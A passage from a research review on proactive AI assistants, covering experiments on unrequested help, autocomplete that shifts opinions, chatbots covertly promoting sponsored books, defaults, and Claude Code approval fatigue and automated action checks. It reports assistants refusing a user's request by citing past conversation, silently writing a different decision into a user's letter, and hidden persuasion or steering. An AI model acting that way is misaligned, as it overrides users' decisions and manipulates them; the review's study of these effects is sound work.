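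Pu, Lazaro and colleagues (2025) looked more closely at disruption by having 18 students try three versions of a programming assistant. One responded only to prompts. Another offered help unprompted, based on what the student was doing in the editor. The full version, Codellaborator, did the same but also made its presence visible and showed the context of its help. Unprompted help made the work more efficient but interrupted it. Codellaborator's cues reduced the interruptions and kept students better informed about what the agent was doing. However, students took about the same time to complete the tasks with all three versions.

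These cues helped, but army pilots did better with a plain display than with one that explained the automation. The reason may be that people can take in a cue that the agent is at work faster than they can read an explanation. This is only a plausible guess, because the study of cues had 18 students and did not directly compare cues with explanations.

### Ready-made sentences and open questions

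Fiction writers may care more than programmers about whose idea something was, since most programmers are happy if the code works. In *Proactive AI as a Catalyst for Creativity?*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) recruited 30 people interested in fiction for a Wizard of Oz experiment, in which a hidden person plays the part of the machine. Half of them played the AI, so the results for writers come from 15 people.

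Each writer outlined two stories in 45-minute sessions. The hidden partner saw the writer's face and screen, heard the writer think aloud and sent suggestions, often starting from a language model's drafts. In one session, the suggestions were next sentences that the writer could add to the story with a click. In the other, they were questions or proposals about the plot, which the writer could "like" but not insert.

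Writers reported significantly more autonomy and a stronger sense of ownership when the AI gave them questions than when it gave them ready-made sentences. With questions, they also gave the AI less credit for the story, but reported more mental effort and time pressure. One writer, however, felt more in control with the sentences.

The writers also rated whether their creative writing skills had improved, and Yin and colleagues report no significant difference between the two styles. A difference would have meant little, since people can't judge well after 45 minutes whether they have become better writers. Someone who struggles with a question about the plot may learn more from it than from a finished sentence, but testing that would require the writers to write a later story without help.

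Every writer received suggestions, so the experiment can compare two kinds of unrequested help with each other but not with no help. Yin and colleagues conclude that the suggestions sped up writing, because writers typed about 1.2 times as fast after a suggestion as over the whole session. But if the hidden partners tended to step in when writers were stuck, typing would probably have sped up afterwards anyway. A holdout test would have separated the two explanations. In interviews, eight of the 15 writers said the suggestions were especially helpful when they were stuck.

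Yin and colleagues also argue that writers can keep their autonomy while the AI contributes a lot, provided that it inspires them instead of writing for them. To measure inspiration, they calculate

inspiration = novelty of the text ÷ similarity to the suggestions

Novelty is how much the words added every ten seconds differ from the words already in the draft. Similarity is how closely the writing after each suggestion resembles that suggestion. Sessions with a high ratio of novelty to similarity tended to combine high ratings for autonomy with high ratings for the AI's contribution. But a writer who ignores every suggestion also gets a high ratio, because their similarity is low, and new words aren't necessarily good ideas. The interviews are more convincing than the ratio. One writer described the plot questions as a spark that led to further writing, with details the writer could develop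 alone.

### Being asked at home

An assistant in the home can act directly, for example by turning off the lights, whereas a story suggestion changes nothing until the writer accepts it. In a 2024 Wizard of Oz experiment, six people each spent about two and a half hours in a studio flat with what they believed was a new voice assistant. They cooked, watched television, played the guitar or lay on the bed with their phones. Six design students, one for each user, watched through cameras, typed the assistant's words and could operate the lights, blinds, television and music. The researchers told the students to anticipate what users needed while adapting to user agency.

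The hidden assistants started or extended an exchange unasked about 30 times per session, but none of them operated a device without asking. All the users wanted to be asked first, even when the assistant guessed correctly what they wanted. When one user was playing the guitar over background music, the assistant offered to turn the music down. He said this was exactly what he wanted, but he would not have liked the assistant to do it without permission, because how loud is too loud depends on the person and the situation. Another user accepted an offer to turn off her music before a film, but said she might occasionally want both and would find it annoying to turn the music back on.

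These reasons fit the threshold rule for acting. A spoken question about the music takes a second or two, so asking is worthwhile even if the guess is rarely wrong. Users could prefer being asked even if they didn't value deciding for its own sake.

The assistants' wording left decisions to users. Most suggestions were phrased as questions, such as "Would you like me to turn off the TV?" When an assistant wasn't sure what a user was doing, it asked before suggesting anything. For example, when one user lay down, it asked whether she was getting ready for bed. Assistants gave advice as information instead of instructions. One mentioned that washing up straight after a meal helps keep bugs away. Another told its user that he could have the music turned off and an alarm set if he felt like a nap, and left it to him to ask.

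Open wording also led to better answers. Users noticed that the assistant remembered what they said and began to give reasons. One user who liked a Korean duo turned down an offer to play their music while she read, explaining that Korean lyrics distracted her and that she preferred pop songs when reading. She had corrected an inferred preference and told the assistant when it applied, whereas a "no" button would have recorded only that she did not want the music.

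Refusing or ignoring an offer did not always mean that the user disliked it. One user declined to have the television turned off but still wanted the assistant to offer again at other times. Another did not respond to information about neck problems because he saw no need to reply to a machine, but he was pleased to have heard it. The assistant in the Friday lunch example was wrong to treat ignored offers as agreement, and treating them as dislike would also be wrong. The researchers recommend asking a follow-up question when the meaning is unclear. They also recommend that an assistant helping with a choice keep making suggestions until the user tells it to stop. That suits someone looking for a film, but it would be poor advice for an assistant that earns a commission on what the user buys.

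The experiment is better evidence of what users like than of how wording affects them. The researchers did not compare different wordings or test an assistant that acted without asking. The design students' restraint is unsurprising given their instructions. No user reported being annoyed, but the researchers interviewed each user together with the person who had just played the assistant, which may have encouraged politeness. The novelty of the flat and the assistant may also have reduced complaints.

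Asking first protects people's control over what happens, but it may do little for their self-image. This may explain why the users insisted on being asked, while asking first made no difference in the PowerPoint experiment. The workers in that experiment rated whether the help made them feel less competent, and an offer to improve someone's presentation implies criticism whether or not the assistant asks permission. When an assistant offers to turn down the music, the user's main concern is how loud it will be, and the offer implies no criticism.

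### Timing help by skin conductance

The hidden assistants could see when someone looked puzzled, but software needs other signals. In *Sensing What Surveys Miss*, Liu, Karoui and colleagues (2026) attached electrodes to two fingers of each of 32 people to measure skin conductance, which rises with arousal, while they answered multiple-choice questions on general knowledge. The software used skin conductance and mouse movements, such as long hesitations, to estimate whether a question was overloading the person. It offered help if the estimate passed a threshold. A person who accepted could mark any part of the question for a language model to explain.

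The threshold started at 12 and changed after every question. A lower threshold meant more offers.

| What happened on the last question | Change in the threshold |
|---|---|
| No offer, right answer | +1 |
| No offer, wrong answer | −4 |
| Offer accepted, right answer | −1 |
| Offer accepted, wrong answer | −2 |
| Offer declined, right answer | +4 |
| Offer declined, wrong answer | +2 |

So someone who got the first question wrong without being offered help would start the next one with a threshold of 8. All participants answered 20 questions under these rules, 20 under the same rules with the signs reversed, and 20 with random changes, in varying order.

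Participants got 62% of answers right under the normal rules, 55% with random changes and 51% with reversed rules, so the gain from better rules is 7 to 11 percentage points. Some of that gain may come from the amount of help people took, because they accepted about ten offers under the normal rules and six or seven under the others. The paper's headline gain of 21 points compares the 62% with 41% in an earlier block of questions, which the researchers used to calibrate the system. That block always came first, so practice may have contributed to the 21 points.

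All three versions used the same sensors and started with the same estimates, differing only in how the threshold changed, so the result is not good evidence that an assistant can use skin conductance to judge when to step in. Under the normal and reversed rules, every change depended on whether the last answer was right, which the software could check because the researchers had supplied the answers. They had also supplied the difficulty of each question. An assistant helping a tenant reply to a landlord would have neither kind of information. Even with both, the software correctly predicted only 61% of the time whether people would say they had needed help.

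Ratings of control rose with accuracy. On a dependability scale, which Liu and colleagues take to reflect the sense of control, participants rated the system 3.6 under the normal rules, 3.3 with random changes and 3.1 with reversed rules. The scale covers whether a system is predictable, supportive and secure, and whether it meets expectations. A person could rate a system highly on all of these while leaving more and more to it.

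Some participants started to rely on the system's help. One recalled waiting for help that never came, and another found such waits frustrating. In the interviews, 22 people said they valued the system's initiative, and three wanted more autonomy. Liu and colleagues warn that well-timed help may teach people to expect it and put off trying. They did not test how participants managed without the help afterward.

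They also cite *Need Help?* as showing that developers began to wait for the AI instead of attempting problems themselves, but Chen and colleagues report no such result. One student in their study worried that relying on suggestions could leave people with a poor understanding of their code.

### Timing, permission and who sets the rules

The experiments differ in too many ways to be ranked by effect size. Three design features show more clearly what they tested.

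| Experiment | When help came | Offering or acting | Who set the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined presentation | At a point fixed by the story | An offer compared with a finished draft | The researchers |
| Programming suggestions | After a pause or an error, with a shorter wait in one design | Offers only | The researchers, though students could request extra suggestions |
| Codellaborator | In response to activity in the editor | Not compared | The researchers |
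| Story writing | When a hidden person chose | Offers only, as sentences or as questions | The hidden person, within the assigned style |
| Smart home | When a hidden person chose | Offers only, though the hidden person could have acted | The hidden person |
| General-knowledge questions | When an estimate of overload passed a threshold | Offers only | The researchers, with adjustments after each answer |

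The evidence is strongest for timing. In one experiment, persistent suggestions put off many programmers who might have liked the same assistant at a slower pace. In another, people accepted 68% of offers under the normal threshold rules, but 39% when the researchers reversed those rules. Neither experiment isolates timing completely, but both show that when and how often an assistant offers help can determine whether people want it.

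There is much less evidence on how offering help compares with acting without asking. The only direct comparison used two imagined messages, one of which came with a draft the reader could ignore. No assistant in these experiments sent, bought or declined anything on a participant's behalf without asking. The army pilots' results with voluntary switches remain better evidence for asking first.

Users did not set the rules for when help was offered in any of the experiments. Students could ask the programming assistant for an extra suggestion but couldn't silence it or slow it down, and several said they wanted to. Some people answering general-knowledge questions wanted to choose when help appeared. OpenAI and Meta now sell assistants with such settings, so an obvious experiment would be to let half the users write their own rules and assign the same rules to the other half, as in the yoked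 flight simulator study.

The trade-off between productivity and felt control was clearest in story writing, where ready-made sentences reduced effort but also reduced writers' sense of autonomy. The persistent programming assistant similarly raised output but was less preferred, though students complained more about distraction than about losing control. On the general-knowledge questions, accuracy and felt control rose together. People answering a quiz mostly want the right answer, while people writing a story also want it to be their own work, which may be why help felt like a loss to the writers. If so, an assistant can do more of the work on an expenses form than on a wedding speech before its user feels less in control.

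The sessions were also short. People spent about 15 to 20 minutes with each version of the quiz, 20 minutes with each programming assistant and 45 minutes on each story. Even the visits to the smart home lasted only an afternoon or evening. Irritation with an assistant might fade or grow over a month, and people had little time in these sessions to form a habit of accepting whatever it proposes. Most participants outside the vignette experiments were students or were recruited from universities, and they may be quicker than other people to try a new tool and to ignore it.

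In most of the experiments, the researchers assigned the task, so the assistant rarely had to work out what the person was trying to achieve. Programmers wanted the tests to pass, and people taking the quiz wanted the right answer. Visitors to the smart home chose their own activities, and even a human could misjudge what they wanted. When a fan of horror films sat down to watch one, her assistant offered to turn off the lights to make it more immersive, but she refused because it would have been too scary.

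## Experiments on whether suggestions change opinions and choices

To test whether an assistant's suggestions change people's opinions, researchers randomly assign people to get different suggestions or none while writing, then measure their opinions without the assistant's involvement, such as in a later survey. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average at the start, so the suggestions explain any reliable difference at the end. The separate measurement is needed because writers may accept a suggested sentence for convenience, so the essay alone doesn't show whether they changed their minds.

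To tell whether an AI's answer changed people's opinions or they just deferred to it, researchers need judgments made without that answer in view. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether a group of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw an AI system's answer and could change their own. They switched in 33% of the cases where the AI disagreed with them and 0.3% of those where it agreed. Some may have come to see the faces differently, while others may just have trusted the AI more than their own judgment.

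### Autocomplete with an opinion

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 American adults to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A third of them wrote alone. The rest had an assistant, based on the language model GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. For half of these writers, hidden instructions made the model argue that social media is good, and for the other half, that it is bad. Everyone then took an opinion survey, and 500 other people judged the views expressed in the posts.

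Writers who used the favourable model were twice as likely as those who wrote alone to argue that social media is good, and the critical model had an equally large effect in the other direction. The effect on survey answers was smaller but still clear. Among people who wrote alone, 35% said social media is good for society, compared with 45% of those who had used the favourable model. The models moved the posts by about 0.5 standard deviations and the survey answers by about 0.2.

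Haste explains part of the effect on the posts, which was about twice as large among people who finished in under 160 seconds as among those who took four to six minutes. But people wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested text. Few people said the suggestions were unbalanced, including only 10% of those whose views the model supported and 30% of those whose views it opposed.

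The experiment had no group with a balanced assistant. Using two models with opposite views largely makes up for this, because any general effect of having an assistant would push both groups the same way. The researchers also didn't ask for opinions beforehand, for fear that people would feel bound by their answers. This is a bigger limitation, because they could compare the groups but couldn't tell whose opinions had changed.

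Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others ran two experiments, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, which Dolan (2026) describes in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in education. On a five-point scale, those whose autocomplete favoured the tests ended up almost half a point closer to its position than those who wrote alone. Reading a list of the model's arguments before writing without help had less effect than the autocomplete, so new information can't be the whole explanation.

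In the second experiment, the researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. People who got slanted suggestions moved from their earlier positions towards the one the suggestions favoured, while those who wrote alone did not. About three-quarters of the people with an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

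Suggestions can apparently change writers' opinions even when the writers reject them, since the shift also appeared among the roughly 30% of writers in the first experiment who accepted no suggested words. These writers chose to refuse, so they may have differed from the others from the start. But Jakesch and colleagues found that people accept fewer suggestions when they disagree with the model's position, so the refusers probably began further from it. That would make their shift look smaller than it was.

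In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied how this might happen by replaying 19 people's writing sessions and asking them what they had been thinking at each point. Suggestions often arrived before the writers had worked out what they wanted to say, so they judged the model's idea instead of looking for their own, then built on the ideas they agreed with. They felt in full control throughout because they could always edit the text. Their sense of agency differed from their actual agency, since they controlled every word but had less part in choosing the subject.

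In 1,291 recorded sessions, Bhat and colleagues also found that people who saw suggestions on a topic were much more likely to write about it, even not counting text they had accepted directly from the suggestions. This evidence is weaker because the model based its suggestions on what the person had already written, so someone heading towards a topic was more likely to get a suggestion about it.

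### When the seller's interest differs from the user's

Researchers chose the slant of the suggestions in these experiments, but companies can earn money by slanting them. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) notes that OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026 and reportedly reached about $100 million in annualised revenue from them within six weeks.

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495. The software randomly marked one in five of the displayed books as sponsored, so a shopper unaffected by the promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Some people used an ordinary search page, and others used one of five leading chatbots.

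| Promotion of sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

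The accuracy figures score anyone who noticed no bias as zero, and most people noticed none. Moving from a search page to a chatbot made little difference by itself, but instructing the chatbot to persuade raised sponsored choices by 34 percentage points over a chatbot that only listed the sponsored books first. When the chatbot hid its persuasion, people chose sponsored books less often than when it persuaded openly, but still much more often than with the neutral chatbot. The hidden persuasion was also harder to spot.

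Salvi and colleagues also examined how the chatbots persuaded people. Nearly all the chatbots praised the sponsored books, but people's choice of sponsored books was most closely linked to how the chatbots treated the other books, such as adding caveats or giving them short, flat descriptions. The researchers didn't vary these tactics at random, so other features of some conversations may have led to both the tactic and the choice. Still, the pattern suggests that an assistant can show users every option while discouraging them from considering most of the options.

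The experiment probably understates what a real advertiser could achieve, because the software picked the sponsored books at random instead of matching them to each reader. But it may also overstate the effect, because people choosing a free book have little reason to be careful. An earlier trial with 233 people, *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), used options that its researchers had classed as harmful. In financial decisions, 62% of people moved towards harmful options after talking to an agent with a hidden aim, compared with 36% after talking to a neutral one. In emotional decisions, such as how to handle a conflict, the figures were 42% and 13%. Giving the agent a set of established psychological tactics made it no more effective. People often move towards poor choices without any manipulation, as the 36% shows, so these experiments need a neutral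 group.

An assistant can also influence a purchase through the questions it asks. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) tested this in 40 simulated shopping cases, with language models in place of shoppers. The sponsored product was the best choice in 16 cases, and after neutral questions the model picked it in exactly those 16. After questions targeted to favour the sponsor, the model picked it in 28 cases, and the 12 extra choices were all worse for the simulated shopper, though still within budget. No human took part, so the size of the effect means little. The method is still a particular risk for anticipatory assistants, because the preferences they infer depend on what they have asked about, and they can form a lopsided profile of a user who answers every question truthfully.

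*Just Ask for a Table* suggests that users can reduce this kind of steering by adding a short prompt. It builds on work by Wu and others, in which most of 23 models recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price when their instructions gently favoured it. The strongest of four prompts cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47, on average, in ten open-source models, and to zero in two OpenAI models. A table puts the alternatives side by side, which makes them harder to pass over. These tests also involved only models, and people have to suspect a problem before they think of adding such a prompt.

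### Do warnings help?

Telling people about the slant achieved little in two of these projects. In the book experiment, the rate of sponsored choices was 61.2% without the warning and labels and 55.5% with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. Given the standard errors, the true reduction could be as large as about 12 points, or there could be none. Salvi and colleagues recruited the people who saw labels in a separate study about two weeks later, so this comparison is less reliable than the one between the chatbots with and without instructions to persuade.

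Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some writers about the bias before they started and told others about it immediately afterwards. Neither approach reduced the shift. "Nothing helped," Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*. Williams-Ceci wonders whether warnings would work better if they appeared beside the suggestions. The book experiment gives some reason to doubt that they would, because its labels appeared beside the sponsored books.

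In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) found that a different kind of warning, about a chatbot's political bias, clearly made it less persuasive. In their survey experiment, 2,144 Americans talked to ChatGPT about an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. The researchers instructed ChatGPT to argue truthfully for the economists' view. Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.86 points, or 28% less, among people who first read that ChatGPT was biased against their own political party and saw a picture of its maker's chief executive with a politician from the other side. A milder message about bias against their party reduced persuasion by 23%. Both messages had significantly more effect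 than one about bias with no political direction.

The transcripts suggest why, since people who got the strongest warning wrote more and argued more. A suspicious person can argue back in a conversation, whereas an autocomplete suggestion appears in the middle of their own sentence. A warning about a political opponent also gives people a motive to resist, which a general disclaimer does not.

But the warning was a poor defence against being misled, because ChatGPT was arguing for the mainstream expert view and the warning mostly helped people keep a mistaken belief. A warning that works by making people distrust a chatbot weakens its good advice as well as its bad advice. The effect did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans, who read opposite warnings about the same chatbot.

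*Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that warnings reduced how much people adopted an AI system's bias. In one experiment, some participants were told how often the system was wrong, and others how often it was right. That approach suits tasks with correct answers, but no one can state an error rate for suggestions about the death penalty or which novel to choose.

### Defaults and the dispute over nudges

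In the writing and shopping experiments, people still had to make a choice. When an assistant acts without being asked, its action works like a default because it stands unless the person reverses it.

Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, combined 58 sets of results, covering 73,675 people, that compared opting out with opting in. Preselecting an option raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations on average, or about 27 percentage points in the studies with a yes-or-no choice. Results varied widely, with 46 showing a significant increase, ten no significant effect, and two a significant decrease. Defaults had more effect on consumer choices than on environmental ones, and more effect when people took them as a recommendation or as something they already had. An assistant that knows its user well and has already made a booking for them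 could easily give both impressions.

*The Limits of Defaults* (2021) cites an experiment on organ donation that included opt-in and opt-out conditions, as well as one that required people to answer.

| Choice in the experiment | Agreed to donate | Closest equivalent in an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Donor unless the person objects | 82% | Acts, and lets the user undo it |
| Person must answer either way | 79% | Makes an offer |
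| Not a donor unless the person signs up | 42% | Stays silent |

The default to donate raised the share of donors by 40 points compared with silence, but by only 3 points compared with asking. Most of the people it added would apparently have agreed if asked, so the default did little to override their wishes. If only 50% had agreed when asked, while 82% remained donors by default, about 32 in every 100 people would have been donors without being willing to say yes. An offer is therefore a more informative comparison than silence for judging whether an unrequested action takes over a decision.

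Comparing an assistant's unrequested actions to preselected boxes on a form probably makes those actions look milder than they are. People filling in a form can see the preselected box, but a user may never learn that the assistant declined an invitation for them.

Defaults are one kind of nudge, a change in how a choice is presented that doesn't remove options or alter prices much. In 2022, Stephanie Mertens and colleagues pooled 447 nudge effects and reported an average of 0.43 standard deviations. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) replied in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*. Researchers tend to publish successes and not failures, which inflates averages, and after correcting for this they estimated an average effect of 0.04. The corrected estimate was zero for nudges that only gave information, and 0.12 for those that changed the structure of a choice, with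 a plausible range from 0 to 0.43. Defaults belong to this second group, on which Maier and colleagues called the evidence undecided. Jachimowicz and colleagues had found no sign that publication bias inflated their own average, but they used older methods and advised caution about the result.

Critics replied that neither 0.43 nor 0.04 means much. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, objected to averaging such different interventions. Maier and colleagues answered in Bayesian Spectacles' *Rejoinder*, having already written in their original letter that some nudges might work even if the average one does not. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) calculates that the model behind the 0.04 implies effects spread widely around zero, with those in the intended direction averaging 0.26. It also traces the largest effect in the data, 3.08, to an experiment in which a cafeteria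 served bigger portions and people ate more. Many customers finished the dish, which reduced the variation in the measure and inflated the result. When measured by total calories for the meal, the effect was about 0.80.

The point about variation is sound, but the 0.26 is less reassuring than it looks because any spread of effects centred on zero has a positive half. The average of that half doesn't help a designer who can't predict which nudges belong to it. Doubts about the overall average are also growing in particular fields. Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026) made a similar correction and reached the conclusion in their title, *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*. None of these averages can replace testing a particular assistant's action on its own users.

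### Held to an earlier direction

An assistant that remembers past conversations can use them to set defaults for the user. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) studied what happens when a user's instruction conflicts with earlier conversations. In one of the 118 public reports Yang collected, a person asked for one more image prompt as a last try. The assistant refused, listed the day's earlier "final" attempts and called the request procrastination. In another, a programmer who wanted to learn had told an assistant at the start never to write complete code. When the programmer later asked for some, the assistant declined, and the programmer was delighted. The programmer had made that rule, whereas the first assistant enforced a preference it had only inferred.

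Yang then tested six models. Each one spent ten rounds helping a simulated executive think through removing an employee called Alex, before the executive asked for a message that went against the direction of the conversation. The models produced it in 197 of 270 trials, ranging from 4 of 45 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to all 45 for GPT-5.5. When five of the models got the same requests with no earlier conversation, they complied every time. Of the 197 messages, 71 contained changes nobody had asked for, such as an added apology.

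In a second scenario, a founder decided during the conversation to keep a company private and asked for an email telling the board. Of 90 responses, only 9 provided that email, 45 withheld it, and 36 announced something else, such as a pause in plans to sell shares to the public. Some of this hesitation might be reasonable, since a human adviser who had just spent ten rounds on the reasons for one course would also ask about a sudden reversal, but it is much harder to defend writing a different decision into the email without telling the founder.

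Yang had 360 Americans manage an imaginary $10,000 investment in a startup. They first used a scripted AI assistant to write a letter supporting it. After the main investor pulled out, all the participants chose to withdraw completely and asked for a cancellation letter. Yang then randomly varied what the assistant did next to see how people responded.

| Assistant's response | Sent a cancellation | Sent a suspension | Preferred suspension at the end |
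|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the cancellation | 88% | 0% | 43% |
| Questioned the decision, citing the user's earlier reasons | 47% | 0% | 65% |
| Questioned it without citing them | 55% | 0% | 57% |
| Asked whether the user wanted its view | 61% | 0% | 57% |
| Openly resisted, citing the earlier letter | 60% | 0% | 60% |
| Wrote a letter suspending the investment instead | 12% | 75% | 70% |

Swapping the letter changed what people did far more than any other approach, and they hardly noticed. They rated the assistant that swapped it as no more inclined to question their decision than one that simply complied. The full text was on the screen, although they could not edit it. When the assistant resisted openly, people noticed more easily and no one sent the wrong letter, but many sent nothing.

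When the assistant questioned the user's decision, citing the user's earlier reasons made no detectable difference. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the effects of objecting or substituting than about the effects of recalling what the user said before. Users sent fewer letters even when the assistant asked permission to comment. Part of that drop may reflect the extra step, because only the assistants that complied or substituted supplied a draft straight away.

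In the groups where the assistant had questioned, resisted or asked permission, people could get the cancellation letter at once by repeating the instruction. Where it had swapped in a different letter, they had to say what was wrong with the content. Those who asked for a change of tone got a tidier version of the wrong letter. Yang did not randomly assign people to these remedies, so the experiment shows that they existed but not how well they would protect people who had not noticed the problem.

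### From shift to steering

All of these experiments found shifts, but good advice also changes minds, and a shift is steering only if the user would not endorse it once shown the facts. The chatbot that corrected economic beliefs reduced people's agreement with a mistaken belief by more than a point on a scale from 0 to 4. Part of that drop might have happened anyway, since DiGiuseppe and Robison chose people who held the mistaken belief and every group had the conversation. Even so, many of those people might be glad of the correction.

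Salvi and colleagues came closest to asking people whether they still wanted what they had chosen after learning about the sponsorship. After choosing a book, people could keep it or take $1 instead, and roughly a third in every group kept it. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the choice again. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each group whose chatbot had tried to persuade them, compared with 3.2 points for the neutral chatbot and a statistically insignificant 1.2 points for the search page. The researchers conclude that people largely stood by their choices.

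This understates the share of people who rejected the influence. Out of 100 people whose chatbot openly promoted books, about 61 chose a sponsored one, but about 27 would have done so with the neutral chatbot, so persuasion changed the choice of only about 34. If those 34 kept their books at the usual rate, about 12 did. Five people changing their minds is one in seven of everyone who kept a book, but could be as many as two in five of the persuaded people who kept one. No one can identify the 34 individually, so we know only that the true share lies somewhere in between. Some may also have given up a book they liked because the deception annoyed them.

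Offering people a choice between the book and a dollar is also a poor test of whether they endorsed their selection. Most people took the dollar even though the books cost $7.40 on average, so they can't have wanted the books much. Someone who gladly kept the sponsored novel might still have preferred the one that the chatbot described in a single flat sentence. The researchers would have learned more by offering to swap the sponsored book for another one.

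Yang asked people for their final intentions before telling them that the replies were scripted. Of the 45 who sent the suspension letter, 34 said they now wanted a suspension and 11 still wanted to cancel, so those 11 had sent a letter that did not carry out their decision. The other 34 answers are harder to interpret, because 43% of people whose assistant complied also came to prefer a suspension. The swapped letter may have changed some people's minds, and others may have adjusted their stated wishes to match what they had just sent.

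Neither autocomplete project asked writers whether they welcomed the change in their views. Williams-Ceci and colleagues told some people about the bias, but their opinions didn't shift back. These people may have endorsed their new opinions, or they may have been unable to tell which part of their thinking came from the suggestions. Asking people whether they endorse a shift can't show which explanation is right if they don't believe the shift happened.

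None of these experiments established how long the shifts last. The second autocomplete experiment spanned weeks, but those weeks came before the writing. The book experiment took a median of 11 minutes, including the second choice, and Yang's took 16. A half-point change of opinion that disappears by the next day would matter much less than one that builds up with every email, and the evidence doesn't show which is more likely.

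## Evidence from assistants in everyday use

Records of ordinary use can reveal habits that take longer to form than most experiments last. But they rarely include a comparison group, and much of the data belongs to companies that sell the assistants.

### Approvals in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that all the clicking "approve" led to approval fatigue. Users then approved 93% of requests. By August 2026 they approved 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

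People can approve nearly every command and still read each one carefully. If 97 of every 100 commands are ones the user wants, someone who checks them all will also approve 97%. Anthropic points out that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they are willing to say no. But a plan contains many choices, and disliking one of them is enough reason to reject it, while most commands are routine steps. The comparison suggests that people pay attention when deciding what Claude should do, but it doesn't show how carefully they read the commands.

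A test with a known right answer gives better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor, which replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command came early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more requests, as one would expect if attention wears out. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the position of the command at random. If it didn't, the testers who reached 50 requests may have been people who clicked quickly from the start. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than someone whose files were at risk. Still, most of them approved the command even though they knew they were being evaluated.

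Many users have stopped answering permission requests. As of June 2026, 49.5% of command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and nearly all of them had a rule broad enough to allow practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests switched off. Skipping the requests can be sensible for a programmer working on a disposable copy of the code. But someone who writes a broad rule for an afternoon's testing has also approved whatever the agent tries the following week.

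On August 14, Anthropic began making automatic approval the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. An automated check reviews Claude's actions in the user's place and blocks those it classifies as too risky. Anthropic's main reason was that people were barely reviewing Claude's actions, while the check stopped 89% of the dangerous commands used to compare the two. It also wanted Claude to work for longer without interruption. Among business customers, people using automatic approval submitted about 25% more code changes, but they had chosen to use it and may have been more productive already.

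Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automatic approval. These figures cover only flagged sessions, and people who approve actions manually may do different work from those who use automatic approval. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in agents that run for hours. The results from the planted commands are harder to attribute to other causes, and they are the strongest evidence so far that an approval button can stop working as a safeguard while people continue to press it.

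In October Anthropic announced that automatic approval would become the default in most of its Claude apps, although its data came from programming. The automatic check targets actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems, which are the most important mistakes to catch in code. An assistant that declines a friend's lunch invitation destroys nothing, but it has made a mistake if the user wanted to go.

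### A week with writing partners

The Claude Code figures concern permission for steps in a task the user had set. *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (Zhang, Davis and colleagues, 2026) is a Google DeepMind study of help that people had arranged in advance rather than requested in the moment. For a week, 16 people at a large software company wrote whatever they liked in a special text editor.

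Each writer could create several AI "partners". The writer gave each partner a role, such as finding evidence, and chose which events should alert it: a pause, the end of a sentence or a text selection. The writer then described when its help would be relevant, for example when a claim had no support. After each event, a language model checked these descriptions and called up at most two partners. A partner appeared as a small tag beside the text, which faded after 15 seconds if the writer kept typing. Clicking the tag opened a suggestion, phrased as a question. With another click, the writer could have the partner write or revise the text, and could then keep or undo the result.

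Setting up a partner led people to plan ahead. Some pictured the finished piece and asked themselves what expertise it would need. Others thought about where they usually got stuck, and one participant said she knew herself well enough to predict what would block her. The users did part of the anticipating themselves, which none of the earlier experiments on unrequested help had allowed. An assistant with instructions from this setup has to infer less about what the person wants, and the person has thought about it before any suggestion arrives.

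The planning also takes work. Writers used 35 of the 54 partners in only one session, so they had to redo much of the planning for the next piece. Everyone was told to create two partners in the introductory exercise, so the study doesn't show how many people would do this work without being told to.

The partners stepped in 1,100 times over the week. Writers responded very differently depending on what had prompted the help.

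| What prompted the help | Times | Ignored | Opened and read only | Had the partner write |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pause | 660 | 64% | 23% | 12% |
| The end of a sentence | 295 | 56% | 15% | 29% |
| Selecting text | 145 | 35% | 10% | 54% |

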